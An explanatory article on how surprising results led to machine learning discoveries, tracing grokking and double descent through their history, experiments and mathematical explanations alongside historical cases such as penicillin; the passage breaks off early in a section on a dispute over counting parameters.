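# Noticing anomalies and surprising results as a source of machine learning discoveries

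## The steps from an odd result to a discovery

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Several of the field's well-known findings began with a result that looked wrong, or that nobody had set out to find. In grokking, a neural network abruptly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. In double descent, a model's error on new examples falls, rises, and then falls again as the model grows. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Emergent features are parts of a network that come to respond to something recognisable, such as the mood of a sentence, without being trained to. People made all four discoveries. AI systems now run machine learning experiments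 too, usually towards a target that somebody set in advance, and what happens when they get an odd result is a separate question.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts them through layers of multiplication and addition with a simple nonlinear step in between. It then outputs other numbers, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". The multipliers and added constants are the network's parameters. A small network has thousands of them, and a large language model has many billions. They start out random, so at first the scores are no better than guesses.

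Training needs examples with known answers and a loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Write θ for all the parameters together, f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, y for the right answer, and ℓ for the penalty on one example. Over n training examples the loss is the average penalty:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The training program works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

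θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the list of those slopes and η is a small step size. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step.

Training error is the model's error on the examples it learned from. A low training error proves little, because a big enough network can simply memorise. Researchers therefore hold back some examples, never use them to adjust the parameters, and measure the error there as well; that is the test error. A model that fits its training examples closely but does badly on unseen ones is overfitting. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 photographs, 50 of which carry the wrong label. Early on it picks up broad patterns and both errors fall. Later it starts to fit the 50 mistakes too, so training error carries on towards zero while test error turns upwards. Hence the standard advice, which goes by the name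 of early stopping: watch the error on held-back examples and stop training once it no longer improves. (Careful researchers use one held-back set for that decision and another for the final score. The difference doesn't matter here.)

### An anomaly needs an expectation

Anyone who has absorbed that advice expects extra training past the stopping point to be wasted or harmful. Suppose such a person leaves a run going by mistake, and the test error stays near its worst for a very long time, then drops almost to zero. For them the curve is an anomaly, a result that conflicts with what the people or systems running the experiment expected. A colleague who has read about grokking would find the same curve ordinary, and so would a newcomer who has no idea what such curves normally look like.

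In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn based his account of discovery on the claim that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm". A paradigm is the set of theories, methods and instruments that a field takes for granted. More exact expectations make smaller departures noticeable. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 because a chemically coated screen some way from his shielded apparatus glowed when he expected it to stay dark. At least one other investigator had seen the glow before him but made no discovery from it.

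Expectations also keep people from noticing anomalies. People who glimpse a trick playing card, such as a black four of hearts, mostly report a normal card without hesitating. Kuhn's more relevant example is a laboratory procedure. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier each tested the gas now called oxygen with the standard test for the "goodness" of air: mix two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shake over water, and measure what is left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and the test relied on the assumption, based on chemists' experience, that any other gas would leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men took it for air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, and partly by accident. With four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained.

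Early stopping is a recipe of the same kind. A program that halts training when test error stops improving never produces the rest of the curve, so a researcher cannot notice anything odd that would have appeared there.

### Five steps

Kuhn held that a discovery begins when someone notices an anomaly, continues as they explore the area around it, and ends only when theory has changed enough that the anomalous result is expected. He thought it was a mistake to look for the moment of discovery, because discovering something means recognising both that it is there and what it is. Priestley, for example, had oxygen in his vessel but took it for nitrous oxide in 1774 and for an unusually pure sort of common air in 1775.

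Dividing the process into smaller steps is more useful for comparing people with machines, because a system might complete one step and stop before the next.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | An experiment or an accident | An observation that somebody keeps and can look at again |
| Register | The observation and an expectation | A judgement that the two conflict |
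| Check | The anomaly and a list of ways the setup could have caused it | Either an artefact or an anomaly that has survived |
| Pursue | The surviving anomaly, time and equipment | Further experiments on when the effect appears and how strong it is |
| Explain | The results of those experiments | An account from which the odd result follows |

An artefact is an apparent effect caused by a bug, a metric or a quirk of the setup. In practice, the steps follow the table's order only loosely, because a good check is often also the start of the follow-up work.

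The discovery of penicillin shows all five steps. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) described a culture plate of staphylococci, a common disease-causing bacterium, on which a stray mould had landed. The bacterial colonies for some distance around the mould had turned translucent. Fleming nearly failed to record this. Sand (2019), in *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?*, quotes a reconstruction by the biographer Gwyn Macfarlane, in which Fleming examined the plate, saw nothing of interest and threw it into a tray of disinfectant. The plate happened to stay dry, and he noticed something of interest only when he picked it out again to show a visitor.

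The odd result was hard to register because bacteriologists of Fleming's generation saw one microbe hold back another nearly every week. Fleming suspected that this familiarity had delayed the study of antibiotics. His colleague Ronald Hare, who claimed to have been in the laboratory that day, recalled that the others glanced at the plate, took it for one more of Fleming's curiosities and forgot about it (Blake, 2025, *The Penicillin Myth*).

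To check the effect, Fleming grew the mould by itself, planted it on a fresh plate, gave it four or five days, and then drew streaks of different microbes outwards from it. Some microbes grew right up to the mould, while others stopped several centimetres short. He tested other moulds the same way and they had no effect, which showed that not just any mould would do. Without these tests, he could not have told from the one strange plate whether he had found a new substance or a fluke.

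Fleming's follow-up experiments went well at first. The fluid in which the mould had grown still stopped staphylococci when diluted 1,000 times, whereas phenol, a standard antiseptic, failed beyond 300. The fluid did no more harm to white blood cells than the plain growth medium did. But penicillin broke down easily, and Fleming and his co-workers, "bacteriologists - not chemists", could not concentrate it. He published in 1929, and few people paid attention. About ten years later, Ernst Chain and Howard Florey at Oxford took up the work, using the strain of mould that Fleming had kept alive, and turned penicillin into a drug.

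The explanation of how penicillin works came last. In 1940 the physician A. D. Gardner saw under the microscope that penicillin had little effect on adult bacteria, while newly divided ones swelled into long filaments and burst. J. P. Duguid proposed in 1946 that the drug interferes with building the cell wall, and a decade of further study largely confirmed this. By then penicillin was already curing people, so a finding can be very useful well before anyone can explain it. But without an explanation, nobody can say where the effect should hold.

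The explanation of how penicillin works also cast doubt on the story of its discovery. If the drug acts only on growing bacteria, it can't dissolve colonies that have already formed, which is what Fleming believed he had seen. Attempts to reproduce his plate by adding penicillin or the mould to grown colonies failed. Hare eventually succeeded by putting mould and bacteria on an unheated plate at the same time and keeping it below 20 °C for four or five days, and weather records show a cold spell of about the right length while Fleming was on holiday. The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein thinks Fleming was instead testing the mould for lysozyme, an antibacterial substance he had earlier found in tears, and was surprised when it acted on bacteria that lysozyme does not harm. Fleming's first notebook entry on the mould describes a planned experiment and dates from 30 October 1928, nearly two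 months after the supposed find. Blake finds Root-Bernstein's version more likely, mainly because it requires less luck. In that version, Fleming noticed a different anomaly, which contradicted a different expectation, weeks later than the usual story says. Recollections from after a success are weak evidence of who noticed what and when, including in machine learning.

### Accident and sagacity

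This process is usually called serendipity, a word that in everyday use has come to mean little more than luck. Horace Walpole, the English writer who coined it, meant something narrower. In a letter of 28 January 1754, reprinted in The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016), he recalled a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip (Sri Lanka) who kept finding out, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not been looking for. One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had gone down the road ahead of him, because the grass, which any traveller might have seen, was eaten only on the left, where it was worse. Morley and de Rond (2010), in *Fortune and the prepared mind*, place serendipity in the observer's response, since the observation by itself may be mere chance. In terms of the five steps, accident can supply the record, but the rest requires sagacity.

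Walpole added that finding a thing you are looking for does not count as serendipity. The sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote a history of the word with Elinor Barber, thought this too strict. His 1948 definition, quoted in *On Serendipity in Science* (Copeland, 2019), requires an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that gives rise to a new theory or extends an old one. "Strategic" means that the observation bears on something more general than itself. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016), which draws on Merton's papers, separates the cases that Walpole's rule admits from the ones Merton wanted to add. The added cases are like that of Charles Goodyear, who spent a decade looking for a way to make rubber withstand changes of temperature and found it when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove. Viagra fits Walpole's rule. It began as a treatment for angina, at which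 it did poorly, and its makers found its real use through what patients in the trials reported.

The difference matters for anyone working to a fixed target. Goodyear's accident would have shown up in any measurement of how well rubber stands heat, but Viagra's success did not show up in the angina scores. Somebody had to take an interest in a result that was irrelevant to the original aim.

A scientist may notice an odd result, think it important, and still not pursue it. Copeland retells a case from the 1950s literature in which two researchers, Thomas and Kellner, independently noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy after a dose of the enzyme papain. Both were curious, but only Thomas investigated far enough to discover what papain does to cartilage. The original study of the case listed things that can prevent such follow-up, including a shortage of rabbits, fixed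 ideas about cartilage, and a more attractive project elsewhere. Merlyn Pryce, Fleming's research scholar, said that such people "don't get beyond being surprised".

People call a discovery serendipitous only once it has proved valuable, as Copeland points out, so the famous cases leave out the anomalies that wasted researchers' time. They therefore don't show that scientists should chase every oddity. Fleming warned that an extraordinary appearance is usually a false alarm. The cases also don't settle the long-running debate over planned research. A 2004 American Scientist review of Merton and Barber's book describes how Irving Langmuir of General Electric used serendipity to argue against rigid planning in industrial laboratories. Yaqub is more cautious, noting that many lucky finds, including Goodyear's, came from research with a definite target, so serendipity alone is not an argument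 against having one.

### Research agents and set goals

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs code, reads the results and chooses the next step. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and the history so far, carries out the command the model writes, adds the output to the history, and calls the model again. The agent's trace is the stored record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. Most agents work toward a set goal, which is a target fixed before the work starts. The goal is usually to raise or lower a number, such as a model's test error, or to answer a question.

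*What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an opinion post on a Springer Nature site, argues that automated systems register surprise only if their designers have made surprise one of the metrics. This is true almost by definition for a program that receives only a score. But the post offers no experiments, and the claim is much less obvious for a language model, which can read an entire log and has learned many expectations from the scientific literature in its training data. Such an agent could write in its trace that a result looks strange and then go back to lowering the test error. It would have registered and recorded the anomaly but done nothing more, much as Kellner did with his rabbits.

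A trace can help show which of the five steps an agent with a set goal carried out. This is harder to establish for Fleming, whose notebook doesn't cover the two months that matter most. In a trace, a remark that a number looks wrong is evidence of registering, a rerun with a new random seed is evidence of checking, and an experiment that doesn't help reach the goal is evidence of pursuit.

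## How a forgotten training run revealed grokking

A team at OpenAI found grokking while studying how many examples of a calculation a network needs before it can do the ones it hasn't seen. They used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 11 + 2 = 1. Modulo 97 there are only 97 numbers, so a researcher can write out the complete table of answers, train a network on part of it and test it on the rest.

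*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to fill in the blanks of the table, much as a person fills in a sudoku.

Their main example is division modulo 97, where dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Before step 1,000, it was already getting nearly all its training equations right. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the unseen half rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, which means the network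 was growing more confident in its wrong answers. The early-stopping rule would have halted this run soon after step 100.

### The accident

The paper doesn't mention an accident. That story comes from journalists, and their versions differ. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Alethea Power told a conference in September 2022 that the team "got lucky", and added, "by lucky, I mean forgetful." The colleague training the network had gone on vacation without stopping the run. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, two of Power's co-authors, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, left some experiments running for days instead of hours and were surprised to find, when they came back, that the experiments had worked. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* says the whole team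 accidentally left the model training, and gives no names.

Perhaps Burda or Edwards was the one on vacation, in which case the stories nearly fit together. They still disagree about whether the pair saw the result first, on their return, or teammates saw it while the person responsible was away. The published curve for division can't settle this because it comes from a different run, for which the team deliberately raised their usual limit of 100,000 steps to 1,000,000 to emphasise how late the improvement can begin. In all three accounts, somebody had meant to stop the forgotten run much sooner.

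The jump was visible only because software kept testing the network on the held-back equations while nobody was watching. The loss on the training equations was already close to zero and showed no sign of it. According to Quanta, the rest of the team also found out through these automatic tests. The researchers still had to recognize that the result was unusual, and Power told the conference, "This is weird."

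A leak of test answers into the training data could have explained the late improvement. Power and colleagues repeated the experiment on twelve operations, with three random starts for each size of training set, and late improvement was typical when the training set was close to the smallest size that worked at all. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the usual limit, even with 95% of the table to train on. A general leak would have let it succeed on that operation too.

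They then varied the conditions. In a table of ways to rearrange five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data the wait disappeared, and training and test accuracy rose more or less together. The team had therefore been working in a fairly narrow range of conditions that produced a long delay. They also plotted the network's internal representation of the numbers and found that for modular addition the numbers formed a circle, but they did not work out how the network used it.

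### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered an even simpler network, a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it grokked after about 10,000 passes through that training data.

The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle wa, and stores the point as a cosine and a sine. Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number, so counting through all P numbers leads round the circle exactly k times and back to the start. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which school trigonometry can do using only the stored values:

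cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero, so the c that equals a + b after wrapping round gets the highest score.

Adding 9 and 5 on a clock face is an example with P = 12. With k = 1, each hour is 30°. The 9 is at 270°, where the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. The 5 is at 150°, where the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock, and 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12.

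The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score only slightly less, at 0.87. A second circle with k = 5 helps because each hour is a 150° turn, so neighbouring numbers land far apart.

| Candidate answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

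The right answer's score is now 1 above the next highest, instead of 0.13 above it. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It's easy to read a pattern into a network, so the more persuasive evidence comes from removing parts of its output. When the researchers removed everything except the five frequencies, the network's loss fell by 70%. Removing those five frequencies instead reduced its performance to chance.

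This explanation describes one network, though the team found broadly the same thing in others they trained. A group at MIT later found a second method, which Quanta Magazine compares to cutting a pizza. The network finds the line halfway between the two numbers' directions and reads the answer from the slice that line crosses. The clock and pizza methods together made up about 40% of the algorithms in the networks the MIT group trained, and the group couldn't decipher the rest.

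### Why the improvement comes late

The circles explain what the network learned but not why it took so long. Much of the answer involves weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the network's weights (its multipliers) slightly at every step. In its simplest form, the update from the previous section becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · ∇L(θ)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, every weight lost 0.1% of its size per step unless the training examples pushed it back up. This favours any solution that gets the same answers with smaller weights, and the circular method needs less weight than memorising thousands of separate sums.

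Because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could check earlier saved copies to see how much of the circular method was already there. They found three phases. The network memorised until about pass 1,400, then built the circular method until about pass 9,400, while training and test loss stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers and test loss suddenly dropped. The change inside the network was therefore gradual, and test accuracy was a poor measure of it. The better measure, however, could be used only after they knew how the finished network worked.

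If the two solutions compete, changing the training conditions should change which one the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner mechanisms of networks, credits Varma and colleagues with using this account to predict two new effects and then confirming both. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised returns to memorising when it is trained further on a much smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, the late improvement stops partway. Because these predictions could easily have failed, confirming them supports the account more strongly than fitting it to a known curve would.

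The network that Nanda and colleagues studied never grokked without weight decay or something similar, yet the OpenAI team had switched weight decay off for their division run. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues offer an explanation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). Softmax, the function usually used to turn a network's scores into probabilities, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Once the network gets every training example right, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that updates after that point mostly go into this scaling, which delays generalization. Eventually the exponential of the top score gets so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the others when it adds them. The computed loss then becomes exactly zero, and learning stops.

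They tested both parts of this explanation. An ordinary network trained without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 stayed at chance. When they replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the network grokked, still without weight decay. When they instead removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, it generalised quickly with no plateau. A larger training set also lets generalisation begin before the arithmetic fails, which would explain the OpenAI run on half the table.

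Researchers still argue about the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the norm. On that basis they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and got rid of it in arithmetic. But in the experiments with the softmax replacement, the norm rose substantially while the networks grokked, so a shrinking norm can't be necessary. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to reconcile the two sides by holding the norm fixed throughout training. Their networks grokked at whatever level they held it, but the wait grew exponentially:

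T ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

ρ is the norm at which the weights are held, divided by the norm at which an unconstrained network groks. Raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles the wait before grokking. The result applies to small networks without the normalisation layers that language models normally have, because those layers separate the size of the weights from what the network computes.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites another way to shorten the delay, a more than 50-fold speed-up that Lee and colleagues achieved by amplifying the slowly varying part of the updates. Grokking also occurs without a neural network. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, among other methods, and shows that padding the inputs with irrelevant numbers can induce it in arithmetic. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that it occurs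 in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and that the right training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. Grokking had looked like a mysterious property of deep networks, but it depends at least partly on how people set up the training.

### Does it happen in large language models?

The evidence for grokking in language models is weaker. These models usually train on most of their text about once, whereas the arithmetic networks trained on their examples thousands of times. There is also no obvious test set, because language models train on predicting text but people judge them on other tasks.

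Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stable, then gave each copy some light extra training so that it could answer benchmark questions. They found no single moment at which the whole model improved. When they grouped the text by when the model memorised it, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions, they found "local" grokking, in which the model began to answer the questions correctly some time after its loss on the matching text had levelled off. The delay was longer for text memorised later. But they had also grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. That grouping guarantees a jump in each group's curve, so only the delays are evidence of grokking.

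Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, objected that the extra training made it unclear whether the pattern came from pretraining, and that the study had no proper held-back set. They trained much smaller models, of 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested them on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. A pair counted as "exposed" if its key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs before they did on unexposed ones; a sixth kind that qualified for the test showed no lag. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such lags, so group size doesn't explain them. But phrases missing from the training text may simply be rarer and harder, and a delay within 2,000 training steps is far smaller than the thousandfold gap in the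 division run.

The term "grokking" is also used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by sudden success in models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. The curve has the same shape as in grokking but a different cause. The sudden rise is in performance on the training problems themselves, so the model hasn't memorised anything beforehand. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theory of such plateaus, in which a model that can't yet solve long problems gets most of its rewards from lucky guesses and learns nothing useful from them.

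None of these studies shows a large language model fitting its training data, staying near chance on unseen data for a very long time, and then getting nearly everything right. Some people hope to see this because high-quality text is running short, though the idea that it could help remains speculative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents much longer training as a possible way around the shortage, and Goedecke discusses a proposal by the writer Gwern to train one enormous model on a deliberately small dataset.

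### A run that ended on time

Grokking is now familiar. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated research system included it in a list of 50 experiment ideas and marked it "not novel". Before the accident, a run that ended after the planned few hours would have looked like ordinary overfitting, so even a very observant researcher would have had no anomaly to notice.

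The same problem affects later negative results. The AI researcher Hattie Zhou asked in MIT Technology Review, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?" Truong and colleagues point out that a high weight norm can seem to prevent grokking in an experiment with a fixed number of steps, when it has only delayed the jump until after the run ends. In the OpenAI experiments, the network might have needed more steps to generalize on the operation it never learned, or it might have been unable to, and the data aren't enough to determine which.

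Researchers can't leave every run going. The OpenAI team's experiments were small enough to repeat on a single graphics processor, so forgetting one wasted little computing time. Irina Rish's group in Montreal found that arithmetic networks which later grokked had oscillations in their training loss early on. Rish suggested to Communications of the ACM that researchers could save computing time by ending runs that lack these oscillations. That would work for grokking because researchers have seen enough of it to know its early signs. They wouldn't know what signs to look for with an undiscovered effect, so they would end the run on schedule.

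## Why double descent was seen for decades before it drew attention

Researchers plotted and published double descent repeatedly from 1989 on, but it became famous only after 2018. Grokking, by contrast, stayed hidden because people ended their runs too early to record it.

### The expected curve and the observed one

According to standard statistics, test error should follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows. A model with too few parameters can't express the pattern in the data, so it does badly on both training and test examples. Statisticians call this error bias. A model with too many parameters also fits the chance details of its training set, so its predictions would change a lot if it were trained on a fresh set, which statisticians call variance. The best size lies in between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance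 trade-off*, quote the warning in a leading textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, that a model that fits its training examples perfectly has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly".

Curve fitting shows both the rule and the exception. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, took noisy points from a cubic curve and fitted polynomials to them. A straight line missed many of the points, and a cubic did very well. Higher degrees did worse and worse, up to the degree that was just high enough to hit every noisy point, where the fit was terrible. Then they tried degree 1,000. That polynomial also hit every point, yet it stayed quite close to the original cubic. (A reader pointed out that this depends on how one scales the polynomial's building blocks. With another scaling, a fit of very high degree overfits too, but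 it does so in narrow spikes around the data points and is still much better than degree 20.)

The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. In double descent, as model size increases, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak around that threshold, before falling again.

### Thirty years of "peaking"

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) traced the curve back to physics in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues published an experiment in *Europhysics Letters* in which they trained classifiers on artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression. Linear regression predicts an output as a weighted sum of the input's features. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the minimum-norm rule picks the set with the smallest sum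 of squares. Vallet's group varied the number of examples instead of the size of the model. Physicists often plotted error against the ratio of the two, and the peak in error sits where that ratio is 1. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, for certain very large models, error starts to fall as soon as the ratio moves away from 1.

The next group worked in pattern recognition, which sorts images and signals into classes. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin reported that a classifier with exactly as many features as examples could improve when given extra random features. Raudys and Duin analysed the peak mathematically that year. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real-world data, and Loog and colleagues invite readers to compare his curves with those Belkin's team published 18 years later.

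These researchers mostly treated the peak as a fault with known remedies. Vallet's group had shown that regularisation helps, meaning any addition to training that discourages extreme solutions, such as the weight decay in the grokking experiments. Duin found that the support vector machine, a rival type of classifier, had no peak. Researchers usually called the effect "peaking", and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how error changes with the amount of data, still discusses it among the ways such curves can depart from their expected shape.

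### The experiments that made it famous

By 2018 everyday practice contradicted the textbook rule. Practitioners routinely trained large networks until training error was close to zero, and the networks still predicted well on new data. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues had shown that such networks could fit entirely random labels, so the networks had enough parameters to memorise their training data. Belkin and colleagues wanted a single curve that covered both the textbook case and the modern one.

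Their clearest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. They computed N random wave-shaped functions of each image's pixels and fitted only the final weights, by minimum-norm regression. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier was useless. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. They also trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Its test error peaked at roughly 50 hidden units, which gave it about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, the number needed to fit all ten outputs for every training image.

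Belkin's explanation is a kind of Occam's razor. A larger model offers more ways to fit the data exactly, so the training procedure can find a smoother one. In a demonstration with ten data points, his team fitted one curve with 40 random features and another with 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the second looked smoother, and the scaled overall size of its weights was about 159, compared with 695 for the first.

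A year later, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the effect in the kinds of network that people used in practice. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave 15% of the training images a wrong label at random. They then trained versions of ResNet18, a common image network, with narrower or wider layers, each for 4,000 passes through the training set. As the networks widened, test error fell, rose to a peak at the width where they could just fit the training set, and fell again.

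The wrong labels made the effect much easier to see. Without them, the CIFAR-10 curve only flattened out near the threshold. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work, describes the peak without label noise as "smaller and easy to miss". The team also found peaks with clean labels, both for image networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and for transformers that translated German into English, so the noise didn't create the effect. They suspect that label noise is just a convenient way to make the task harder for the model to capture.

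They then proposed that model size is only one way to reach the threshold. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

Test error should peak wherever this number is close to the actual number of training examples, however the experimenter got there. Longer training raises the number, so a single large network should pass through the threshold during one run. With noisy labels, test error in wide networks did fall, rise and fall again over time. In medium-sized networks it fell and then only rose, so early stopping was the right advice for those. Christopher Olah, whom the team thank in the paper, had suggested plotting test error against both model size and training time, and that plot led them to investigate the effect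 of training time. According to MIT Technology Review, Lauro Langosco and colleagues have argued that grokking and double descent are aspects of the same phenomenon.

More training data can also make a model perform worse, because a larger training set takes a larger model to fit, which moves the peak in test error toward larger models. Some of the translation transformers did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000, which the team said had surprised them. The proposal remains informal, since they set ε to 0.1 without a principled reason and couldn't predict how wide the region of poor performance would be.

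### Why error peaks at the threshold

For minimum-norm regression there is an exact answer. Trevor Hastie, a co-author of the textbook that Belkin's team quoted, helped work it out. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, start with isotropic features, which are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, s the variance of the noise in the training answers, and r the strength of the signal, meaning the sum of the squares of the true weights. When both numbers are large, test error approaches

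s · g / (1 − g)  for g below 1

r · (1 − 1/g) + s / (g − 1)  for g above 1

The error here is the average squared distance from the true, noise-free answer, so a perfect model scores 0 and a model that always predicts zero scores r. With s = 1 and r = 5, the formula gives:

| g | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
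| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.33 | 4.08 |

At g = 1 exactly, the error is infinite.

The smallest possible case, one training example with one feature x, shows where both columns come from. Suppose the answer is b·x plus some noise. The only weight that fits is the answer divided by x, which equals b + noise/x. If x is close to zero, a little noise ruins the estimate. If the example has 100 features instead, the minimum-norm fit divides by the sum of their squares, which is almost never close to zero, so the noise does little harm. But one example covers only one direction out of 100, so the model misses about 99% of the signal. With many examples, the divisor that matters is how much the examples vary in the direction where they vary least, and it gets closest to zero when there are as many features as examples.

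In this model, error after the second descent is never as low as it was at the start of the curve. Past the threshold, it reaches a minimum of about 3.47 at g ≈ 1.8, then climbs back towards 5. Before the threshold, the error rises all the way from zero, with no U shape. The true signal lies entirely in the features the model has, so a small model misses none of it. The formula therefore accounts for the peak and the fall after it, but not for why very large networks are better than small ones.

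Changing the assumptions can reverse that result. If part of the signal depends on features the model lacks, adding features can help enough that the lowest error lies beyond the threshold. If the features are many noisy readings of a few hidden quantities, error can keep falling no matter how many the researcher adds. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, also found that, past the peak, error sometimes falls towards its minimum.

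The formula depends only on the ratio g, so the table read from bottom to top also describes a model of fixed size that gets more data. With 1,000 parameters, the error rises from 3.5 with 500 examples to 10.45 with 909. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this case, which shows the same effect as the translation experiment but without a deep network.

We don't yet know how far this explanation applies to deep networks. The reasoning about a single, fragile solution at the threshold is plausible for them, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging several networks helped a lot near the peak, as expected if each network fits noise differently. But exact results exist only for simpler methods, and the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that a complete theory "remains elusive".

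### The dispute over counting parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argued that the double descent curves for methods other than neural networks came from joining two different curves end to end. Alicia Curth, a Cambridge statistician, told MIT Technology Review that she was uncomfortable with treating modern machine learning as "some kind of magic".

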